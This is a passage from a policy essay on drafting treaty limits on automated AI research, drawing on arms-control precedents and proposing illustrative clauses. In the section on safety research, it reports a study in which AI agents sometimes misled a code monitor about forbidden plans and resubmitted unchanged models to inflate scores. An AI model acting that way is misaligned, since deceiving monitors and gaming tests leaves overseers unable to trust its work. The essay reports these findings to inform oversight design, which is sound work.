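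The exception for law enforcement did not list the permitted chemicals or limit their quantity. In 2002 Russian forces ended a siege in a Moscow theatre by pumping in an anaesthetic gas, which killed more than a hundred hostages. States argued for years about whether the exception allowed such chemicals. In 2021 they decided by majority vote that it did not cover aerosols that act on the central nervous system.

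A treaty on AI research could also require that the amount of computing a laboratory uses fit its stated purpose. A laboratory would fail this requirement if it claimed that its agents were only testing a customer-service product, but scheduler records showed that they had used 5,000 chips for training runs. Comparing quantity with purpose would be less reliable than in chemistry. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that sarin has no civilian use, while the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so an AI inspector has to ask whether a capability is dangerous. The inspector would also need to know roughly how many chips an honest project uses, which changes every year.

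#### "Tested in an ABM mode"

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted the defences that the United States and the Soviet Union could build against each other's long-range missiles. To prevent either side from secretly upgrading ordinary air defences, Article VI forbade testing them "in an ABM mode", but the treaty did not define the phrase. In the 1970s the United States suspected the Soviet Union of testing an air-defence radar in this way, and in 1978 the two governments agreed on a fuller meaning in the Standing Consultative Commission, which the treaty had set up for such questions.

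A larger dispute concerned Article II of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which described a missile defence system as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Most readers took this as a description of 1972 technology, and so thought the treaty's ban on developing and testing space-based systems also covered whatever came later. In 1985 the Reagan administration, which wanted to develop lasers in space, held that the ban applied only to the listed components and that the treaty allowed the development and testing of systems based on new physical principles. Much of the Senate objected, and the Clinton administration returned to the older reading in 1993.

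By then both countries were building defences against shorter-range missiles, which the treaty permitted, and had to decide when such a defence became capable of stopping long-range ones. In 1997 they signed statements that set numerical limits. An interceptor no faster than 3 kilometres per second was allowed if nobody had tested it against a target faster than 5 kilometres per second or with a range above 3,500 kilometres. Each side could measure the target's speed from a distance. The statements never took effect, because the US administration did not send them to the Senate, and the United States left the treaty in 2002.

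"Mode" describes the purpose of a test, while speed and range describe the test itself. Moving from the first kind of definition to the second took 25 years. "Unattended" and "research" have the same defect as "mode" until a drafter attaches something measurable to them. The word "currently" shows the risk of defining an activity by a list of techniques. A treaty that defined AI training as "currently consisting of" pre-training and post-training would invite the same argument that was made in 1985.

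#### An explosion of any size

In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. According to War on the Rocks, both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests. A later agreement set a precise cap of 150 kilotons on them, but in the 1980s the United States said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded it, based on seismic estimates that scientists disputed. A clear number does not prevent disputes about measurement, as METR's three time horizons for one model also show.

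The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires each state "not to carry out any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". It does not define "nuclear explosion" or set a threshold. During the talks, some governments wanted to allow very small tests, and a threshold would have legitimized them. The United States reads the text as a "zero-yield" standard, which rules out any self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. In 2019 the head of its Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not keeping to that standard, which Russia denied.

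The disputed tests, if they happened, would have been too small for the treaty's monitoring network to detect reliably. A better definition therefore would not have settled whether they happened, though it might have clarified what the two governments were arguing about. A ban on all automated AI research would have the same detection problem, since work on eight chips is as hard to detect as a tiny explosion.

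#### Research defined by what it might produce

American rules on gain-of-function research, which gives a virus or other organism new abilities, are the closest parallel to a limit on AI research. In 2014 the government paused funding for experiments it could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or transmissible in mammals. In 2017 the health department introduced a review of experiments that would enhance a "potential pandemic pathogen", meaning one likely to spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness.

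In 2021 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) told Congress about an experiment in Wuhan that it had funded through the American group EcoHealth Alliance. In the experiment, mice infected with a modified bat coronavirus became sicker than mice infected with the original virus. The NIH said the project fell outside the 2017 definition because nobody had shown that those bat viruses could infect people. Three years later its deputy director, Lawrence Tabak, told Congress that the agency had funded gain-of-function research in the generic sense of the term. Both statements could be true because they used different definitions.

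A 2024 policy replaced much of this with lists of organisms and of experimental outcomes. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, Donald Trump signed an executive order with a new definition, covering research that makes an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible if the results could have "significant societal consequences". The order gave the White House science office 120 days to replace the 2024 policy. It also requested a framework for screening purchases of synthetic genes, which the Institute for Progress was still urging the office to produce in 2026.

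All of these definitions require scientists to predict a result, with words such as "anticipated", "likely" and "could". Whether an experiment breaks the rule depends on what its designers expected, and two honest experts can expect different things. MIRI's ban on research that "would" improve AI capabilities has the same weakness. The Wuhan grant also contained a condition that was much easier to check, which required EcoHealth to report immediately if a modified virus grew ten times as much as the original. The NIH said EcoHealth had failed to report promptly, and EcoHealth disputed this, but their dispute was about a measurement and a date. A treaty on AI research could similarly require a laboratory to stop and report when an experiment raised a model's score by more than a stated amount, whatever anyone had expected.

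### A general ban with a list attached

A treaty can combine precise rules with a broad prohibition. Abbott and colleagues describe how the 1957 Treaty of Rome, which founded the European Economic Community, did this for competition law. Article 85 named practices that the drafters could identify in advance, such as agreements to fix prices. Because the drafters could not foresee every harmful practice, the article also prohibited agreements whose "object or effect" was to distort competition. European courts and regulators later worked out what the general prohibition covered.

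The general ban on AI research can cover conduct that nobody foresaw, and a list of observable facts can settle most cases without a hearing. The list works through presumptions, so once an inspector finds a listed fact, the laboratory must explain it. The wording and numbers below are illustrative, and the list's terms are defined in the earlier clauses.

> Each Party shall prohibit and prevent any entity in its jurisdiction from carrying out automated AI research that named persons do not direct. Persons direct research if they choose its aims and main experiments, know the reasons for those choices, and can stop it. Each of the following facts is presumed to show a breach: (a) more than 24 unattended agent-hours on one task; (b) a chain of two or more agent-launched training runs; (c) use of compute for automated AI research above the monthly limit; (d) the absence of a record that this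 Treaty requires. When an inspector reports a listed fact, the facility has 30 days to show, from records made at the time of the work, that named persons directed it. If the facility does not, the inspector shall report a breach. An inspector may refer any other conduct to the Standing Commission, with the facts she observed. The Commission shall decide within 90 days by a two-thirds majority and publish its reasons without confidential details. It may add the conduct to the list. A decision on unlisted conduct applies only to conduct after its publication.

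Suppose an agent spends two days making training code faster and picks each attempt itself. Because the run totals 48 agent-hours, the inspector reports a listed fact. The laboratory then produces an engineer's plan, dated before the work began, that sets the target, lists the kinds of change to try and explains why. It also produces a message in which she stopped one line of attempts. Together these may be enough to show that she directed the work. Under the 24-hour rule alone, the run would have been a breach.

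Now suppose an engineer approves an agent's suggested experiment every morning for 60 days, so none of the listed facts is present. The inspector notices that every approval came within four seconds of the suggestion and refers the case to the Commission. The Commission might decide that a person who has not opened the results has not chosen the experiment, and add approvals of this kind to the list. The laboratory would not be found in breach for the first 60 days, but other laboratories would learn that such approvals are not enough.

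Suppose inspectors refer all 54 projects flagged by the broad test to the Commission, which then hears the laboratories' explanations. If the hearings clear 95% of the lawful projects and mistakenly clear 10% of the breaches, about four breaches and 2.5 lawful projects remain. Roughly 62% of the findings would then be correct, compared with 8% of the flags. The Commission would still have to hear about one case a week, and laboratories would have to explain 50 lawful projects a year.

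#### Objections to the combined form

Putting the burden of explanation on the laboratory makes it easier to punish bad record-keeping than bad research. A small company might lose a case that a large one with a compliance department would win. The burden is easier to defend if the treaty specifies which records to keep, because the laboratory would then lose only for a failure it could have avoided.

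Explanations also reveal more sensitive information than logs of, for example, how many hours an agent worked. An engineer's reasons for choosing one experiment over another may be among a company's most valuable secrets, and a laboratory might accept a finding of breach to avoid handing them over. The Institute for Progress suggests using AI inspectors that, like Scher's automated reviewers, would report only a finding, and would then have their memories wiped. It also says that verification technologies for AI, including these inspectors, are not mature, and that by optimistic measures barely 50 people in the world work on them.

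Laboratories may act as if only the listed methods are prohibited, especially since the clause does not punish the first use of an unlisted one. Applying the Commission's decisions to past conduct would be a stronger deterrent, but it would also punish laboratories for failing to guess what "direct" meant. Drafters could apply the decisions retroactively only to conduct that a laboratory tried to conceal.

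The Commission is the hardest part to negotiate. The Standing Consultative Commission could act only when both superpowers agreed, so it could not settle the argument of 1985. A majority vote would avoid deadlock, but powerful states dislike letting others make the final decision. Abbott and colleagues report that during the drafting of the International Criminal Court's charter in 1998, the United States pressed for precise definitions of each offence to avoid delegating broad authority to the court. Washington and Beijing might accept a list they had negotiated line by line but refuse to let a third country's expert apply the general ban to their laboratories.

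Governments might also be reluctant to accuse each other or each other's friends. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that states have historically not requested challenge inspections, which one state demands of another at short notice, when a great power backs the suspected violator. They suggest that anomalies in computing data should trigger inspections automatically. The list does something similar, because an inspector's report starts the 30 days without a government having to accuse anyone.

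### Whether to write the definitions now

In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, published in Hyperdimensional in early 2026, Dean Ball argued that policymakers should not yet set safety or security standards for advanced AI. He considers the problem important, but he doubts that officials "sitting around a table" could design good standards and thinks trying would probably make safety practices worse. He also expects advanced AI to change both what standards can achieve and what people want from them. He would let laboratories write their own safety plans, as laws in California and New York already do, and add independent auditors to check that the laboratories follow those plans.

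The gain-of-function rules support part of this view, because the US government used four definitions in eleven years and still had to argue about what it had funded. Chemical weapons are the easier case. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say the chemical treaty's 1997 inspection procedures still largely work because the weapons have not fundamentally changed, while AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

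The Institute for Progress recommends that the US government's AI testing center develop guidelines in advance, with thresholds for unacceptable risk, commitments about what happens when an AI system crosses one, and required levels of human oversight. It thinks the main value lies in the planning, and does not claim that current automation justifies applying the guidelines or ask governments or companies to commit to any particular set. It warns that if serious harm occurred before such guidelines existed, the public would demand action and might get something crude, such as a ban on data centers. It also recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to develop guidelines jointly.

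Ball's disagreement with a treaty definition is narrower than it looks, because he objects to officials telling laboratories how to make AI safe, which requires officials to know how. A treaty definition requires negotiators to know which events to record and count. That is easier, though the ABM Treaty shows that they can get it wrong too. Ball's alternative, auditing AI companies, also needs definitions. He compares the auditors to financial auditors, who check accounts against agreed accounting principles, and he complains that ambiguities in the laboratories' plans currently end in arguments on the internet. An auditor would find it as hard as a treaty inspector to check a company's claim that it keeps "appropriate human oversight" of its agents.

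Waiting for better verification tools doesn't avoid the problem either. Most of the five years that Harack and colleagues estimate would go to designing and installing equipment, and engineers can't design a device to measure unattended agent-hours until somebody decides what counts as one. The Institute for Progress adds that without such tools, governments that wanted a reliable agreement would need measures as intrusive as large-scale inspections or shutting down data centers, so "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing.

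Ball's argument is stronger when applied to fixing the numbers. Nobody has good evidence that 24 agent-hours is safer than 48, and diplomats would find it hard to give up a number they had spent a year negotiating. Governments could first agree on the events, the counting rules and the records, and have laboratories start keeping those records before any thresholds are set. A year of logs would show how long agents already work alone and how many lawful projects each possible threshold would catch. But the laboratories would see these figures before the negotiators did, and could use them to decide which thresholds to argue for.

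## Writing the exceptions and the rules for amendment

A limit based on a year of laboratory logs would still need exceptions, because the logs would include a lot of work that nobody wants to stop. It would also need a procedure for changing its numbers, because the agents that produced the logs would soon be out of date. Both the exceptions and the changes can weaken the treaty without anybody breaking it.

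### Work that nobody wants to stop

Some exceptions become unnecessary if the drafter chooses the right act to limit. Under the clause on unattended work, counting starts only when an agent trains or tests an AI model, so the clause doesn't affect an agent that spends a week building a payroll program. A treaty that limited agents' coding in general would have to exempt ordinary coding assistance. Laboratories could then write training software under that exemption, because code that loads data from a disk looks much the same in a payroll program and in a training run.

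Commercial software is harder to exempt, because many products contain an AI model. A retailer whose agent adjusts its customer-service chatbot overnight is training and testing an AI model. The drafter could exempt companies that train no models above a certain size, but many important ideas can be tested with only a few chips. A large laboratory could pay a hundred small companies to have their agents test one idea each. To prevent this, the treaty has to count research that one company does for another toward the customer's limits, which an inspector can check from contracts and payments.

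The exemption for narrow applications in the paper by Scher and colleagues has a similar gap. Its examples include medical diagnosis, industrial automation and "scientific discovery". Machine learning is a science, so an agent looking for better optimizers could qualify if the exemption didn't also require that the research not advance general capabilities. That condition is easier to apply to a model than to a method. If a model is trained only on protein structures, an inspector can be fairly sure that it won't do AI research. But a method that makes the protein model cheaper to train may work just as well on a language model. A drafter could exempt the model because of its data and still require the laboratory to report the method.

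MIRI's "controlled" category, for restricted research that may continue under monitoring, also works as an exception. Researchers can ask the treaty body's research division whether a project is controlled or prohibited, and the division can move the boundary in response. Scher and colleagues compare this with American nuclear secrecy law, under which information about making atomic weapons is secret from the moment somebody creates it until the government releases it. A treaty should specify whether a project may continue while the division decides how to classify it. Allowing it to continue gives the laboratory a reason to ask complicated questions that take a long time to answer, while making it wait means a slow division can stop harmless work.

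Both versions of MIRI's draft let the treaty body make exceptions to the training limits by authorizing runs above 10^24 FLOP for purposes such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. In the version on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, an exception needs approval from two-thirds of a 15-member council. In the paper, the body can grant an exception unless the United States or China vetoes it, so one can pass if neither government objects in time.

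### Safety research that looks like capability research

Safety research is the exception with the most support and probably the hardest to write. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which Anthropic published in August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small, freely downloadable models. The behaviours included deception, inventing facts, and sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user's mistaken belief.

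Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the earlier results, chose a training method and wrote a short paper describing it. A monitoring model then checked the code. If it approved, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip, and a separate program scored the result on three to five safety tests. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, according to Anthropic, and they also improved scores on a test the agents had never seen.

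The agents also beat 28 experienced safety researchers, who proposed methods for seven of the ten problems. On average, the agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents because each researcher had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

Only the tests make this process specific to safety. If they measured mathematics or programming instead, the same agents would probably be doing the work that a limit is meant to restrain. The training methods are general too. On power seeking, 95% of the proposals used preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one answer over another and which developers also use to make models more helpful. For some of the ten problems, safety is also hard to separate from usefulness, because a model that stops inventing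 facts or exploiting flaws in its tasks is a more useful assistant.

The study would break several of the draft clauses. Five agents choosing their own experiments reach 24 unattended agent-hours in less than five hours, and 240 in two days. In a follow-up, Claude Sonnet 5 helped to train a more capable AI system. It spent about 60 hours testing more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores slightly higher on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. The best set closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full safety training. Anthropic calls this solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, because it needed so few examples. The website's Article VIII restricts improvements in the efficiency of AI development, so an inspector could reasonably classify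 this safety result as restricted research.

A limit on computing power would hardly affect any of this work. Chen and colleagues collected 1,601 proposed methods. At half an hour each, training all of them would take about 800 chip-hours, or 3 × 10^21 FLOP at the chip's top speed. Under MIRI's draft, a single run may use more than three times that much before anyone has to report it.

The case for an exemption is that safety research has to keep up with the models already in use, and agents make that research cheap. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. Scher and colleagues would not rely on agents to solve the main problem, because early systems may be untrustworthy or unable to solve it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) adds that even without sabotage,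 agents could produce research with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice, leaving a laboratory wrongly confident that its next model is safe. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to safety problems without a clear score. An exemption limited to problems with clear scores would be the easiest to check, but it would cover the safety work that most resembles capability work and leave out the open-ended questions.

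### Purpose, method or destination

The wording below and all later wording in this section are illustrative. A drafter could exempt safety research by its stated purpose:

> The limits in this Treaty do not apply to research intended to make AI systems safe.

The Anthropic study would qualify for the exception, and so would a laboratory that had its agents improve a model's mathematics and described the aim as fewer false answers. Agents may write such descriptions without being asked. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases, and in eight of them the agent tried to mislead the monitor about a forbidden plan. One agent planned to include banned training data and reasoned that it could "defend it as a generic pressure pattern".

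The study's safeguards make a stated purpose harder to fake. Each agent's paper was locked before any result came in, and a second monitor rejected the method if the code differed materially from the paper. A treaty could adopt these safeguards, but they would show only that the laboratory did what it described, and the method might still improve capabilities.

The exemption could instead depend on the method:

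> The limits do not apply to research that tests or examines a model without changing its weights.

The treaty could exempt research that leaves a model's weights unchanged, which an inspector can check by comparing the fingerprint of the weights before and after. This exception would protect tests for dangerous abilities and research into how models work internally, but it would exclude the whole Anthropic study, which changed weights. Adding a list of permitted training methods wouldn't help much, because the list would have to include preference optimization.

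The last option is to restrict where the results may go:

> Agents may carry out safety research for any number of hours if no weights, training data or code leave the project before an approver approves the transfer.

Under this wording, inspectors check access permissions, copies and approvals, and have to judge motives only when something is about to leave. Safety research has to leave to be useful, so the exception depends on that approval. The results are also easy to smuggle out. The winning data for Claude Opus 4.8, about 2,400 examples, would fit on a memory stick, and an engineer can remember a good idea. Anthropic has published the code for the agents' whole process, so another team could run it with other tests in place of the safety tests.

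The destination wording seems the best starting point, because it leaves records and allows the research to happen, but it needs a test for methods before they leave the exempted research. The study rejected any method that made a model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. A treaty could use the same check in reverse and hold back any method that made the model clearly better at them.

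> The limit on unattended agent-hours does not apply to a registered safety project. Before the project starts, the facility shall register the behaviour that the project aims to reduce, the tests that will measure it and the models that agents may change. An entity's registered projects together may use no more than 1% of its research compute. No weights, training data or code may leave a project until an approver approves the transfer. Before the approver decides, the facility shall run each capability test in the Annex once on the original model and once on the changed model. If the changed model scores higher on any test by more than the margin in the Annex, the transfer also requires the treaty body's consent.

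The word "once" matters because a laboratory could otherwise repeat the capability tests until the changed model happened to score low. In 26 of the 39 cases of cheating, the agent tried to raise its score in a similar way, resubmitting an unchanged model and relying on random variation. Since each test is a job on the cluster, an inspector could find the extra attempts in the scheduler's log.

The exit test can detect only the abilities it measures. A laboratory that knew the Annex tested mathematics could use a safety project to improve programming. Requiring a person to choose each project's direction would not prevent this. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own, and the two groups performed similarly. The requirement would therefore hinder safety research very little, but it would probably do just as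 little to slow a disguised capability project.

### Moving the work instead of stopping it

The Institute for Progress would set thresholds for risky automated research and give laboratories that passed one incentives to move chips and staff to other work. Those resources could go toward wider use of existing models, new applications such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, or research that makes models safer or society more resilient. The Institute thinks that under this policy AI could still improve much faster than it does today. It leaves open whether the government should influence where the resources go.

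This might make a limit easier for companies to accept, since they would keep using their chips. But inspectors would have to check where the computing power came from and where it went. The hypothetical laboratory in the section on computing power used 8 million chip-hours for automated research in a month when it was allowed 5 million. It could relabel the other 3 million as safety research without changing the work. An inspector could object that 3 million chip-hours is more than 3,000 times the training time of all the methods in the Anthropic study. The laboratory could reply that harder safety problems need longer experiments, which Chen and colleagues also expect.

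Under the draft clause, registered safety projects could use only half a million of those chip-hours. The rest would have to go to experiments that people chose or to customers. Moving compute to customers is the easiest of these changes to verify, because customers' requests arrive from outside the laboratory.

### Why a fixed cap loosens

The cap in the clause on successor models weakens as training methods improve. If the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor *g* each year, a cap of *C* allows after *t* years what once took

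*C* × *g*^*t*

The table applies this to a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

| Yearly improvement | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^24 |
| 3-fold | 3 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| 6-fold | 6 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 |

Scher and colleagues use a figure of threefold a year, but other estimates of past progress are lower. The 22,000-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues re-examined averages about 2.5-fold a year, and the part they could account for with small models averages at most about 1.5-fold. The rest seems to depend on scale, so the higher estimates may be the better guide for runs near 10^24 FLOP.

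Sixfold a year is a guess about what automation might do. Efficiency would have to improve about 1.6 times as fast as it does at threefold a year, since 3^1.6 is roughly 6. METR's estimate of the speedup in AI capabilities progress in 2026 had an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, so sixfold is plausible if efficiency has sped up in the same proportion, but nobody has shown that it has.

A treaty that limited research would slow these gains. If it halved the pace, a threefold gain each year would become 1.7-fold, as in the first row of the table. It probably couldn't stop them altogether. Scher and colleagues expect some progress despite the ban, and propose that the treaty body test new models to measure it. They also point out that progress can come in jumps. By one estimate they cite, the Transformer alone brought a 7.2-fold saving, or about two years of ordinary progress.

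### Four ways to change a number

#### Technical annexes

Formal amendment is too slow to keep up with changes in AI research. Scher and colleagues note that states have never amended the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or the Outer Space Treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a quicker route, but its ordinary process is also slow. Under Article XV, as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), an ordinary amendment needs a special conference, with a majority of all member states voting in favor and none against. It takes effect only when every state that voted for it has ratified it.

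The quicker route covers changes to the lists of chemicals and to other annexes on administrative or technical matters. The head of the treaty's secretariat has 60 days to assess a proposal, and its executive council then has 90 days to make a recommendation. If the council is in favour and no state objects within another 90 days, the change binds every member 180 days after notification, without ratification. The process can take 420 days. A cap on training that loosens threefold a year would loosen by a factor of 3.5 in that time. If a state objects, the next conference of all the members decides.

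Adding Novichok nerve agents took longer. According to the Government of Canada's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2021), the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed the change in October 2018. The conference adopted it in November 2019, and it took effect for Canada in February 2021. Over those 28 months, the same cap would have loosened almost 13-fold.

The delay did limited damage because the convention's general ban already covered Novichok. A treaty with a training cap would have no such ban unless the drafter added one. A government could also deny that lowering the cap is a "technical" matter, since a lower cap would stop its companies from training their next model. The convention's drafters foresaw part of this problem and kept the rules on challenge inspections out of the quicker procedure.

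#### A secretariat with power to redefine

MIRI's Article III allows much faster changes. The head of the treaty body may immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of chip clusters that need monitoring and the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would pose a security risk. The change expires after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. In the paper's version, approval requires the agreement of both the United States and China, so either can let the change expire by withholding its agreement. In the website version, the council tries to reach consensus for 24 hours and then decides by a majority of those voting. If only the minimum of ten members are present and all of them vote, six governments could change which research is forbidden worldwide.

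States other than the two founding council members have less say under the paper's version. Those two members can amend the agreement itself by consensus, and MIRI's *Summary* mentions no vote by the other parties. A state that disagrees can leave after a year's notice, but it must first give up or disable its larger chip clusters.

Laboratories lose predictability, because a method might be banned overnight and a 60-day run might exceed a limit set after it began. The paper's Article III also omits Article VIII from the list of articles whose definitions the body may ordinarily change, although Article VIII refers to Article III for that purpose. A company could use this inconsistency to contest a change to Article VIII's definitions.

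#### Automatic indexing

A treaty could lower the cap by formula, much as some tax thresholds rise with inflation. States would consent once, when they ratified the formula, and laboratories could plan years ahead.

A fixed rate will probably be wrong, though. Suppose the cap falls threefold every year. If the treaty slows research and efficiency improves only 1.7-fold a year, the cap will be about five times tighter after three years than the states intended. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the cap will be eight times looser. The treaty body could instead measure the rate by training a reference model every year and recording how much compute it needed to reach a set score. But it could use only the methods it knew about, and each laboratory would have a reason to hide its best ones to keep the cap high.

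#### Expiry dates

The cap could also lapse on a set date unless the parties renewed it. This protects consent best, because no government remains bound by a number it no longer accepts. But what would follow the lapse is unpredictable, and a government that dislikes the limit only has to wait. A stricter fallback would reverse that incentive. If the cap dropped to a tenth of its value whenever the parties failed to agree on a new one, the states with the largest laboratories would have the most reason to negotiate, but also the most reason not to sign the treaty.

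| Method | Who must agree to each change | Notice for laboratories | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical annex | Nobody, if the council is in favour and no state objects; otherwise the conference | Normally 180 days | The cap loosens while states deliberate |
| Secretariat | Its head for 30 days, then the council | Possibly none | A few officials or governments decide for everyone |
| Indexing | Nobody after ratification | Years, at a fixed rate | The rate may be wrong |
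| Expiry date | Every party, to renew | Until the date | The limit may disappear |

### A clause on changing the cap

The methods can be combined so that the cap falls by default and a council corrects the rate.

> The training cap in the Annex falls by half on 1 January each year. Before 1 October, the Council may by a two-thirds majority set a different cap for the following year, no higher than the current cap and no lower than a quarter of it. Any other change to the cap requires an amendment. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General may lower the cap at once for up to 30 days, but may not do so twice for the same reason. A new cap applies only to training runs that begin after it takes effect. The Council may narrow an exception by a two-thirds majority, but only an amendment may widen one.

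If the cap is 10^24 FLOP in 2028 and the Council does nothing, it falls to 2.5 × 10^23 by 2030. With threefold yearly gains, a run at that limit is equivalent to 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP in 2028 terms, compared with 9 × 10^24 if the cap had stayed fixed. If gains turn out to be sixfold, the Council can reach the same 2.25 × 10^24 by cutting the cap to a quarter of its previous level each year.

The last sentence of the clause applies the same amendment rule to exceptions as to the cap, because widening an exception loosens the treaty just as raising the cap does. This rule could block a sensible change, such as a new safety exemption that a majority of the Council wants. The capability tests for safety projects would also need yearly revision, since models soon score well on old tests.

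The cap cannot keep halving indefinitely. After ten years it would be about 10^21 FLOP, which 16 H100 chips can reach in less than a day, and MIRI's draft lets anyone keep that many chips without monitoring. Inspectors would be unable to tell who was obeying the cap long before then.

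## Testing a complete draft on disputed cases

Each draft clause above closes one way around a limit. A treaty would put these clauses in a single article, where they could overlap or leave gaps. The illustrative article below combines them, and its Annex would hold their definitions, counting rules and record-keeping duties.

> 1. Each Party shall prohibit and prevent any entity in its jurisdiction from carrying out automated AI research that named persons do not direct. Persons direct research if they choose its aims and main experiments, know the reasons for those choices, and can stop it.
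>
> 2. The same duty covers training a model whose total compute exceeds 10^24 FLOP, and beginning a notifiable run less than 90 days after the weights of any contributing model last changed.
>
> 3. Each of these facts is presumed to show a breach of paragraph 1: (a) more than 24 unattended agent-hours on one task; (b) a listed decision without an approver's prior approval; (c) an entity's use of more than 10% of its monthly research compute, or more than the amount in the Annex, for automated AI research; (d) the absence of a record that the Annex requires.
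>
> 4. When an inspector reports such a fact, the facility has 30 days to show, from records made at the time, that named persons directed the work. If it does not, the inspector shall report a breach.
>
> 5. Paragraph 3(a) does not apply to a registered safety project. No weights, training data or code may leave the project until an approver approves the transfer. If the changed model beats the original on a capability test by more than the margin in the Annex, the transfer also needs the treaty body's consent.
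>
> 6. An inspector may refer any other conduct to the Commission, which shall decide within 90 days. The decision applies only to later conduct.

A notifiable run is one that requires advance notice to the treaty body, and a contributing model is one that the notice must name.

Two inspectors might well apply this article the same way, but its drafters are poor judges of that because they already know what they meant.

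### Trial inspections and mock exercises

In the late 1980s, the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention were arguing about challenge inspections, which one state could demand at any site in another. Governments feared that inspectors would see unrelated secrets, especially nuclear ones. Britain tested the idea by holding practice inspections at its own government sites. A minister told Parliament that these trials would help negotiators write effective provisions (Hansard, 1989). By November 1990, the Ministry of Defence had completed six of them in two years (Hansard, 1990).

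*Inspections on Request* (Cooper, 1990), by a technical adviser to the British negotiators, describes how the early trials went wrong. Inspectors had to fight for every bit of access, and when they finally entered a building and found it empty, they became more suspicious. The hosts then tried letting the inspectors choose what to see. At an air force station that stored nuclear weapons, the inspectors chose 20% of the bunkers. At a site that made parts for nuclear weapons, the hosts divided a sensitive building into about forty zones and let the inspectors choose up to 20% of them. Staff covered secret equipment beforehand, but only objects too small to hide anything the treaty banned.

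Cooper thought that this free choice nearly ruled out chemical weapons in any zone. But inspectors who pick 8 of 40 zones have only a 20% chance of picking the one zone where something is hidden, and a 61% chance of picking at least one if there are four. The method works mainly as a deterrent, because the host cannot predict which zones they will pick. An inspector at an AI laboratory could pick 20% of its projects in the same way, and the laboratory would keep the other 80% private.

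The trials changed the treaty's text. Greco (1991), in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, reports that by November 1991 the draft protocol on inspections included "managed access", meaning access on terms that protect secrets. Britain had also proposed its method of random choice for sites important to national security. The finished Chemical Weapons Convention, in *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, lists that method among the measures a host may use. The list also includes covering equipment and logging off computers, which Cooper had recommended.

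A trial can show that a procedure works, but governments may still not want it. Johan Molander, a Swedish negotiator writing in the same bulletin as Cooper, said the British trials had shown that managed access could protect even nuclear sites. But the trials did not settle who would make the final decisions about an inspection. China still wanted a political body to examine each request first, and the United States was undecided. In 1991 the United States, Britain, Australia and Japan proposed that the inspected state would have to approve the boundary of the site.

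Trials run by friendly hosts also miss disputes that an unfriendly host would start. In *Still Rudderless*, Smithson describes American officials turning back inspectors' equipment after the treaty took effect. The approved list called the tape on the equipment "frangible, fractural, adhesive seals", but the inspectors had labelled it "tamperproof". The two sides also argued over how many munitions inspectors could tag in each storage magazine. The treaty mentioned agreed seals and markers but gave no number. American officials suggested two, and the sides compromised on three for magazines that the Americans said held a single chemical agent. The Americans still insisted on three for magazines holding two agents, though Smithson thought at least six were necessary.

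Negotiators sometimes can't agree even on questions that experts find simple. Walker (2024), in *Lessons from the Chemical Weapons Convention Negotiations and Implementation*, recalls that states never agreed on criteria for deciding whether an old chemical shell was still usable, although an ammunition expert could have told quickly from rust or a bent casing. Inspectors used criteria that a few states supplied. Walker, who worked on the treaty for the British government, says this made no practical difference. That is probably partly because nobody much wanted the shells. States would probably care more about the criteria for a new training method.

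Paper exercises can find problems that small trials don't. Most trial inspections used teams of about ten, according to Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. In May 2002, 28 experts from eight countries spent three days on an invented inspection of a 700-acre chemical complex. The scenario called for 30 inspectors but gave them only two airlines, each with ten free seats a day, so the team could not all fly in on the same day. It also included an invented source, intercepted phone calls and a government with reasons to deny everything. Scher reports that no state had requested a real challenge inspection by 2026, so exercises are still the best evidence of how one would go.

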